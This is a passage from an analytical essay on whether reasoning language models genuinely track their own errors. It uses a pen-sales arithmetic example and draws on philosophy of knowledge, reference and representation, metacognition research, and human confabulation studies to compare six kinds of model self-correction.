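Cohen's kappa, the usual check, would not have given a clear warning. It measures agreement between labellers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen2.5-7B's kappa with the panel was 0.64, not far below the 0.71 of gpt-oss-20b, which got the trend right. An overall figure can't show that a judge's mistakes are concentrated in one of the groups being compared, so researchers should check the judge separately on each group. But sixty sentences give only rough estimates. The 95% interval for the panel's 15.9% is 4.4% to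 36.0%.

In another of their audits, with 40 continuations, Qwen2.5-7B detected only 26.8% of the revisions that the panel found. A judge like that would miss most of the repairs in the "step changed" column.

The judge's prompt also affects how often its labels match human labels. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the prompt used for the main results produced matching labels in 63% of the cases compared, while a prompt with a stricter definition of self-correction did so in 84%. A small set of human labels can therefore help researchers choose a prompt before the main study.

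Human labels are slow to produce and often uncertain. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, three experts spent about 84 hours in total annotating 184 failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. A scheme for scoring diagnoses should record which labels were initially uncertain, because a model that names a different step from the label may be right.

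### Planted and natural errors

Planting errors avoids much of this labelling. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) used planted errors to test human readers because natural ones are hard to control. They checked by hand that each faulty trace contained exactly one intended error. Readers located the error, then chose its type from five options, only two of which were ever correct. A similar list would make the "fault described" entry easy to score, but an explanation in the model's own words would still need a judge.

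Planted errors are a biased sample, because the researcher needs a correct solution to start from. This excludes problems the model can't solve, where many natural errors occur. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had solved in all six formats they were comparing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also uses only problems that the model had solved.

Planted errors suit the moved-error test, which compares two versions of the same trace. Natural errors are needed to estimate how often a model's diagnoses are right in ordinary use, and the two sets of results should be kept separate. The natural traces should be a random sample that includes right answers, because a sample of only wrong answers would leave out every case in which the model found and corrected its mistake.

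## Whether correcting the wrong step still tracks the error

In case (b) of the pen problem, the model labels a correct subtraction as the error, but its revision removes the effect of an incorrect division. The division error may have triggered the revision even though the model misidentified it. Whether the model tracked its error depends on what tracking requires. At a minimum, the model's response, whether an announcement, a revision or both, must depend systematically on its errors. Philosophers working on knowledge, reference and animal minds have debated what else tracking might require.

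Here is an argument that case (b) falls short:

1. A model tracks an error only if it represents that error.
2. A mislocated diagnosis represents a different step.
3. So a model that gives a mislocated diagnosis doesn't track its error.

The argument has a gap. Premise 2 is about a sentence in the trace, while premise 1 and the conclusion are about the model. A model could internally represent the bad division while writing a sentence about the subtraction. The argument works only if nothing in the model represents the error except the diagnosis. Yuan and colleagues' probe of internal states gives some reason to doubt this, although it predicted only that the answer would be wrong, not which step was.

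### Would the model have revised a correct trace?

One way to reject premise 1 is to hold that tracking needs only the right kind of dependence. Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such a dependence as part of a theory of knowledge. According to Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from a 1981 book, a person S knows that p when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
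2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

A belief that meets conditions 3 and 4 "tracks" the truth, in Nozick's term. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* calls condition 3 by its usual name, the sensitivity condition. To apply it, we consider the situations where p is false that are most like the actual one, and ask whether S would still believe p. Condition 4 requires that S would believe p in nearby situations where p is true, so happening to believe a truth is not enough to meet it.

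Nozick's account doesn't refute premise 1, because condition 2 requires a belief that p, and such a belief represents p. To get a rival to premise 1, one has to adapt the account by putting a response in place of the belief:

- If the trace had contained no error, the model would not have responded.
- If the trace had contained an error in slightly different circumstances, the model would still have responded.

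Neither condition mentions what the response represents, but both are too easy to meet unless we limit what counts as a response. The wrong answer of 62.22 euros also depends on the bad division, but a model doesn't track its error by getting the answer wrong. The response has to be one that deals with errors, such as announcing one or going back to revise. This concedes a little to premise 1, but a response can have this role without describing any particular error.

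Kou and colleagues' experiment with planted errors comes close to directly testing the adapted conditions, because its correct openings are about as similar to the faulty ones as openings without the error can be. Neither condition held without exception, so tracking has to be a matter of degree for a model that picks its words partly at random. One measure of that degree is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which was 48.3 percentage points for "wait" in the final OLMo-3 RL-Zero model.

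Whether case (b) passes depends on the claim. "Step 3 is wrong" fails condition 3 because the model makes this claim even though step 3 is not wrong. "Something in the trace is wrong" may pass. Suppose the model stopped because it had reached 15.56 sets. If it had written 45 at step 2, it would have reached 15 sets and carried on, so the general claim depends on the error as condition 3 requires.

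But a model that flags subtractions whatever they contain could produce the same text. Its general claim that something is wrong, inferred from flagging the subtraction without grounds, would be true only by luck. Nozick discusses a similar example, of a kind Edward Gettier first described. Two people are in my office, and I have good evidence that the first owns a Ford. The first doesn't, but the second, a stranger, does. My belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true and justified, yet it isn't knowledge. It fails condition 3, because I would still have believed it if the stranger had not owned a Ford. The model's general claim fails the same condition, because the model would have flagged step 3 in the correct trace too. To find out which kind of model wrote case (b), a researcher would have to run it on the correct trace.

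Even the model that stopped at 15.56 may fail condition 4. Suppose the slip had given 36 defective pens instead of 40. That would leave 144 pens, which make exactly 16 sets and bring in 64 euros. The answer is wrong, but a model that stops only at a fractional number of sets would miss the error. About one wrong value in nine would go unnoticed this way, because any multiple of 9 gives whole sets. Whether the model meets condition 4 depends on whether a slip to 36 is a small enough change in circumstances to count, and Nozick leaves such judgments to intuition.

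The same condition excludes some diagnoses that depend on the error only through an experimenter. Nozick imagines a person floating in a tank, unaware of their surroundings, while operators stimulate their brain to make them believe they are floating in a tank. The belief is true, the fact is part of its cause, and the person would not have the belief without the tank. But the person doesn't know it, because the operators could just as easily have produced a different belief or none. In their main experiment on locating errors, Samanta and colleagues asked models for their mistakes only after an answer key had shown that the answers were wrong. The models' statements that they had made a mistake therefore coincided with real mistakes because the researchers had used the answer key to decide when to ask. Many of the models might have said nothing if the researchers had not asked.

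The sensitivity condition usually includes a method: S knows p by method M only if, were p false, S would not believe p by M. The method matters when a model could have come to announce an error in two ways. Suppose the model stopped because of the 15.56, but it also habitually doubts its final answer and would have announced an error anyway. The plain condition fails, because the model would have announced an error even if it had made none. If the method is held fixed, the condition holds, because a correct trace would not have contained a fractional number of sets to prompt the announcement. But it is hard to say what the method was. "Noticing 15.56" and "looking over the trace" could both describe the same event, and the condition can hold under one description and fail under the other.

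In case (c), the announcement and the change depend on different things. The model blames step 1, leaves 180 in place and rounds 15.56 down to 15. Its claim that something is wrong can pass on the same assumption as in case (b). The rounding, however, is a response to leftover pens, and it depends on the error only because the error produced a fraction. If the shop sold pens in sets of 8, the correct trace would give 135 / 8 = 16.88 sets, and the model would rightly round that down too.

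In case (d), the announcement may depend on the error exactly as in case (b), but the answer stays at 62.22. On a counterfactual account, the model then tracked its error in what it wrote about its work but not in the work itself, so there is no single verdict on whether it tracked the error.

### "The slip in step 3"

People can often refer to a thing while describing it wrongly, and perhaps a model can too. If so, a diagnosis that mislocates an error could still represent the step where the error occurred, contrary to Premise 2.

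Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, distinguishes two uses of phrases such as "Smith's murderer". Suppose someone finds Smith's body and says, with no idea who did it, that Smith's murderer is insane. The remark is about whoever killed Smith, and Donnellan calls this use attributive. Now suppose Jones is on trial for the murder and behaves strangely in the dock, and a spectator says the same words. The spectator is using the phrase referentially, to pick out Jones. Even if Jones is innocent, the spectator has said something about Jones.

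By the same reasoning, "the slip in step 3" could refer to the slip in step 2 even though the location is wrong, just as "the murderer" can refer to Jones even though he did not commit the murder.

How far Donnellan's distinction helps depends on the wording of the diagnosis. In "The slip in step 3 made the number of sets fractional," the description gives the wrong step, but the rest of the sentence is true of the slip in step 2. In "The subtraction in step 3 is wrong," the description fits the subtraction, and the claim about it is false. The distinction doesn't help with this second kind of diagnosis, which includes case (b), because the error isn't in the description.

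Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, describes such examples differently. Two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and agree that Jones is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" refers to Jones under the rules of the language, but the speakers are referring to Smith, the man they have noticed and want to talk about. Kripke calls the first semantic reference and the second speaker's reference. Applied to a diagnosis, this distinction would make premise 2 true of the sentence and possibly false of the model. Step 3 contains no slip for the words to refer to, but the model might be referring to the slip in step 2.

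Something has to connect the model to that slip. The two people can see Smith, and they have beliefs and intentions about the man they see. Whether a language model has such intentions is unsettled, so it is better to look for connections that an experiment can test.

A causal connection to the error isn't enough for the announcement to track it. The bad division helped produce the 15.56 and so, perhaps, the announcement. But so did the correct product at step 1 and the wording of the question, and the announcement isn't about those.

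The connection would be stronger if the step the model names changed regularly with the location of the slip. For example, a model might write "step 3" when the slip is at step 2 and "step 4" when the slip is at step 3. Every diagnosis would be false, but a reader who knew the pattern could find each slip by looking one step earlier. The moved-error test can reveal such a pattern if the researcher records which step the model names in each version. The score proposed for that test would be 0 here because the model never names step 2, so a score of 0 can't by itself show that a model fails to track its errors.

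The model's next step is also evidence. To write 135 in case (b), the model needed the right number of defective pens, which it had earlier got wrong. But it may have worked out 45 from the question without comparing it with the 40, as models seem to do when they bypass an altered step. In that case, the right number would have no connection to the slip.

A researcher could test this further by adding a line to the trace confirming that 180 − 40 is 140. The spectator at the trial could still say "I mean the man in the dock" after being told that Jones killed nobody. Similarly, if the model was referring to the bad division but misdescribed it, it should now turn to step 2 more often than to other steps that nobody has confirmed. If it withdraws the announcement or picks one of the remaining steps at random, it probably wasn't referring to any particular error.

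Case (c) has only the causal connection. The 15.56 may have prompted the announcement, but the model keeps both the 40 and the 180 it identifies as the error. It changes only the number of sets and writes nothing about a quarter of 180.

Someone who labels traces has only the text to work from. Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, adds a category that suits this task, public reference, which is reference to the object that the publicly available cues indicate the speaker has in mind. If a model writes "in step 3 I took a quarter of 180 wrongly", the number refers to step 3, but the rest of the sentence shows that the model means the division in step 2, so a labeller should record step 2. In case (b), the wording and the change both indicate the subtraction, so the public reference is to step 3 whatever happened inside the model.

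On Donnellan's attributive use, a vague announcement can be about the model's error even when a more precise one is about a sound step. Suppose the model in case (d) writes that some mistake further up made the number of sets fractional. This is about whatever mistake made the number fractional, which is the slip in step 2, and it is true even though the model has not located the slip.

### What an error signal is for

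Dependence alone can't explain a false alarm. In case (f) the trace is correct, so the announcement has no error to depend on, yet it still seems to be about one. Fred Dretske's and Ruth Millikan's accounts of representation allow for this. On their accounts, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or what the things that use it need it to correspond to. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" misrepresents an empty tank because its function is to show how much fuel there is. Living things get such functions from natural selection or learning. An announcement could similarly have the function of indicating errors and sometimes occur without one.

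It is hard to say exactly what a signal has the function of indicating. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske discusses bacteria from the northern hemisphere that contain tiny magnets. These align the bacteria with the Earth's magnetic field, which points downwards there, so they swim away from the surface oxygen that would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into that oxygen. One could say that their magnets then misrepresent where the safe water is, or that they correctly indicate the local magnetic field, which is no longer a guide to safety.

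The pen problem has a similar chain. The bad division leads to 140 pens, the 140 pens lead to 15.56 sets, and the 15.56 sets lead to the announcement. The announcement might have the function of indicating the origin of the error, its point of exposure, or just numbers that look odd. A change in the size of a set would help to distinguish a response to the slip from a response to odd numbers:

| Pens in a set | Sets with the slip (140 pens) | Sets without the slip (135 pens) |
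|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15.56 | 15 |
| 8 | 17.5 | 16.88 |
| 5 | 28 | 27 |

A model that responds to fractions would announce an error in both traces for sets of 8 and in neither for sets of 5. A model that responds to the slip would announce one in every trace with 140 pens and in none with 135. With sets of 9, as in the original problem, the two models would behave alike. The table can't separate the origin of the error from its first consequence, because the 40 and the 140 always occur together, so the researcher has to move the error to tell them apart.

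Dretske's own solution relies on learning. If an animal can learn new signs of the same danger, no fixed list of signs covers what its alarm responds to, so the alarm's function must be to indicate the danger itself. Some models also have more than one route to a correction. Kim and colleagues found that open reasoning models sometimes backtrack after a visible contradiction and sometimes from doubt alone. But only a study of training could show that models keep adding routes because they lead to real errors.

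*Biosemantics* (Millikan, 1989) instead defines what a signal represents by what must be true for whatever uses the signal to do its job. Swimming along the magnetic field benefits the bacterium only if the field leads to water without oxygen, so the signal represents the direction of that water. In a trace, the text that follows an announcement uses it. In case (b), that text recalculates the number of good pens. For this to succeed in the normal way, the error has to be somewhere in what the model recalculates, but it doesn't have to be in the subtraction. On this reading, the announcement amounts to "redo the number of good pens", which was the right thing to do, although the sentence about the subtraction is false. In case (c), the error was outside what the model changed.

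An announcement also needs a history to have a function, and the training history of current models gives little support for a precise function. Rewarding right answers doesn't separate true diagnoses from false ones that lead to the same answer. Fine-tuning on ready-made traces favours wording that resembles those traces, whether or not the model has made the mistake described. This training might at most give an announcement the function of sending the model back to redo part of its work. To give it the function of indicating where the error is, the reward would have to depend on naming the right step.

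### Signals that guide without describing

Researchers who study metacognition have a similar dispute. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) defines metacognition as a set of abilities for controlling and monitoring one's own cognitive activity, and distinguishes two forms. In procedural metacognition, a signal about how a task is going guides what the individual does next, and the individual needs no concept of a thought or a mistake. Conceptual metacognition consists of judgments about oneself and the task, based on beliefs and theories.

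Much of the evidence for the procedural form comes from animals and small children. In one experiment that Proust describes, rats had to identify the main smell in a mixture and then wait several seconds for a reward. They could give up waiting and start a new trial, and they tended to do so when they were less certain. The activity of some neurons predicted whether the choice had been right. In another experiment, children of three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects and later picked the object that went with each animal. They rated their confidence the same whether or not they had remembered the pair, but when they had been right, they looked longer at the faces on the rating scale that stood for high confidence.

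By this standard, case (b) can be a success. If some signal of trouble made the model rework the number of good pens, the model monitored and controlled its own work, and the false sentence about the subtraction is a separate failure at the conceptual level. The silent correction in case (e) can also be a success if a signal of trouble prompted it. Case (d) is not a success, because the announcement doesn't guide anything the model does.

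Proust reports that the psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Peter Carruthers hold a more demanding view, that metacognition requires an ability to represent mental states. A model would then need a thought about its own thought. Case (e) contains no sign of one. Case (a) might not either, if the model writes only that a quarter of 180 is 45, which is a thought about numbers. "I divided wrongly" comes closer. Cases (b), (c) and (f) can all qualify, because this view doesn't require a thought about one's own thinking to be accurate.

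Those who take the stricter view can object that signals throughout the mind and body adjust behaviour, and few of them have anything to do with awareness of thinking. Proust answers that metacognitive signals are about the processing itself. Such a signal might reflect how long an answer took to come, or how many alternatives came to mind, rather than what the answer was. In experiments with a fixed level of reward, animals' choices still follow their chances of being right, which a simple attraction to rewarded stimuli wouldn't explain.

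Robert Hampton's rules for animal experiments, which Proust sets out, make this dispute testable. An animal must have a main task that researchers can score, and its performance must vary. It must also have a second response that regulates the first, such as declining a trial, and this second response must improve its results. The second response must not rest on direct competition between stimuli, on cues in the environment or on the animal's own visible behaviour, such as hesitation. For a reasoning model, the main task is the problem and the second response is the announcement or the return to an earlier step. Case (d) fails the rule that the second response must improve results. The rule against outside cues is harder to satisfy, because a model's trace is visible to everyone.

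### People who respond to one thing and name another

People, too, can respond to one cause and name another. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected many examples and argued that people often explain their behaviour by applying general theories about what causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking.

Norman Maier's 1931 experiment is the closest to case (b). People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. They usually solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to one cord, swinging it like a pendulum and catching it while holding the other. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord when asked where the idea had come from, even after persistent questions. Some had also seen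 Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

Their solution depended on the swinging cord, but they explained it by something else. If we say that they responded to the real hint, we should probably also say that a model can respond to its real error while blaming another step. A defender of premise 1 can answer that they must have seen the cord move, so they represented it, though not as the source of their idea. This answer keeps premise 1 but weakens it, because a model with the faulty line in its context represents that line in the same undemanding sense, and case (b) then satisfies the premise.

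In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked whether it had made a difference, virtually everyone said no.

In another of their studies, people read a passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional effect they reported, but 86% of those who had read it believed it had increased the effect. People who had not read it predicted much the same when they were shown it afterwards. A shared idea of what moves readers would explain both sets of answers. A model's diagnosis could likewise come from a general idea of where mistakes occur. To test this, a researcher could give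 a second model the question and the wrong answer, without the trace, and ask which step was most likely at fault. If it picked subtraction as often as the first model did, the first model's diagnosis would probably reflect that general idea. The same test could show that a correct diagnosis, as in case (a), was only a good guess.

Nisbett and Wilson list weaknesses in their studies. People who gave another cause may have been partly right, because the hidden influence was seldom the only one. Some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. And they asked for explanations seconds or minutes after the event, so their results do not rule out that people interrupted in the act could report accurately. A reasoning model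 writes its diagnosis in the middle of the work, which might make it more accurate. More importantly, "step 2 is wrong" is a claim about a line of text that the model can check, whereas the passers-by had to explain a choice, so the comparison fits claims such as "I misread the question" better.

In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010), Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists copy words while a program secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into words they had typed correctly. When asked about errors, the typists took the blame for the inserted ones and the credit for the corrected words. But their typing slowed down after their own errors, even when the screen showed the right word, and did not slow down after the inserted ones. Logan and Crump concluded that typists have one process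 that checks the screen and another that checks the keystrokes.

When the program corrected a typist's real error, the typist's speed still tracked the error, but the typist denied making it. This is strong evidence that a false report can exist alongside a working error signal, though it doesn't show that a model has both. The result also points to a flaw in many experiments on models. When researchers plant an error in a trace and the model writes "I made a mistake", the model correctly reports that the trace contains an error but, like the typists, wrongly takes the blame for it.

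### Rereading a trace

This raises the objection that even in case (a), the model may not be monitoring itself. It goes back over its trace as a reader of a text, and could find the same slip in the same way if another model had written the trace. A teacher who marks a pupil's homework isn't self-monitoring, so it's unclear why a model that checks its own work in the same way would be.

Hampton's exclusion of outside cues supports the objection, since the cue here is in the text, where anyone can use it. The objection is stronger still because most language models compute their internal state at any point from the text so far. The same text produces the same state whether the model wrote it or a researcher pasted it in. Unlike the typists, whose fingers held a record independent of the screen, a model has no separate record of having written a line. Tsui found that models treat an error in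 their own reply differently from one in a user's message, but this difference also comes from the text, which contains markers showing who is speaking.

One reply is that the trace is part of the model's thinking. A person multiplying long numbers on paper does some of the work on the page and checks that work by looking at it. A model likewise computes each new line from the earlier ones. The strength of this reply depends on the problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altering a step usually led to a wrong answer on long arithmetic expressions. When that happens, the model is using the written steps to calculate, so checking them checks its reasoning. On easy school problems, the model usually reached the right answer whatever the altered step contained, so checking the text may show little about how it got the answer.

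A better reply is that a model can get information from its trace that the words alone don't contain. Suppose that at step 2 the model gave 45 a probability of 70% and 40 a probability of 5%, but random sampling produced 40. Another reader sees only the 40. When the model continues, its internal state can still reflect that it favoured 45. That preference is a fact about the model, similar to the cues in Proust's account, which concern how the processing went rather than what the answer was. Many errors may be of this sort, because Li, Song and colleagues found that models seldom repeat an error consistently when they face the same operation again.

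This reply supports a limited kind of self-monitoring, in which the model monitors how well the text fits what it would have been inclined to write. An inserted slip would clash with the model's preferences just as its own slip does, so the model can't use this signal to determine who made the error. The signal also fails for mistakes that the model favoured when it made them, such as a confident misreading of the question.

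Researchers could test for such an advantage by having a model and an equally capable one look for errors in a trace that the first model wrote. If the model that wrote the trace finds more of its random errors than the other model does, it is probably using information beyond the text. In the closest existing result, from He and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on its own traces, but many of the errors in those traces may have been ones R1 was likely to make, rather than random ones.

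### The six cases compared

The argument against case (b) goes too far if it rules out every kind of tracking. A model that stopped because of the 15.56, and would not have stopped in the correct trace, has tracked the fact that something went wrong. It hasn't shown that it tracked the bad division in particular, because a different mistake with the same consequence might have produced the same words. Showing that would require its diagnosis or repair to change when the error moves.

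The table assumes that the fractional number of sets prompted the announcements in cases (a) to (d). The column on function also assumes that an announcement's function is to indicate an error and the part of the work to redo. The training of current models may not support this second assumption.

| Case | Counterfactual dependence | Reference | Function | Procedural monitoring | Thought about its own thought |
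|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Blames step 2 and fixes it | Passes for "something is wrong", and for "step 2 is wrong" if the named step moves with the error | The slip in step 2 | Accurate | Yes | Yes, if it concerns the model's reasoning and not just the numbers |
| (b) Blames step 3 and writes 135 | Passes for "something is wrong", fails for "step 3 is wrong" | The sound subtraction | Accurate about what to redo, wrong about the faulty step | Yes, if the signal led to the recalculation | Yes, but false about the step |
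| (c) Blames step 1 and rounds down | Passes for "something is wrong", fails for "step 1 is wrong" | The sound multiplication | Accurate that there is an error, wrong about what to redo | Doubtful, since the rounding responds to leftover pens | Yes, but false about the step |
| (d) Announces a mistake and answers 62.22 | The announcement passes, but there is no repair | The slip in step 2, if the model means whatever went wrong | Accurate but unused | No | Yes |
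| (e) Writes 135 without comment | Passes if the model would have left a correct trace alone | None, as there is no diagnosis | No announcement to assess | Yes, if a signal of trouble led to the change | No sign of one |
| (f) Announces an error in a correct trace | Fails | No slip to refer to | Misfires | Only if such signals usually improve the model's results | Yes, but false |
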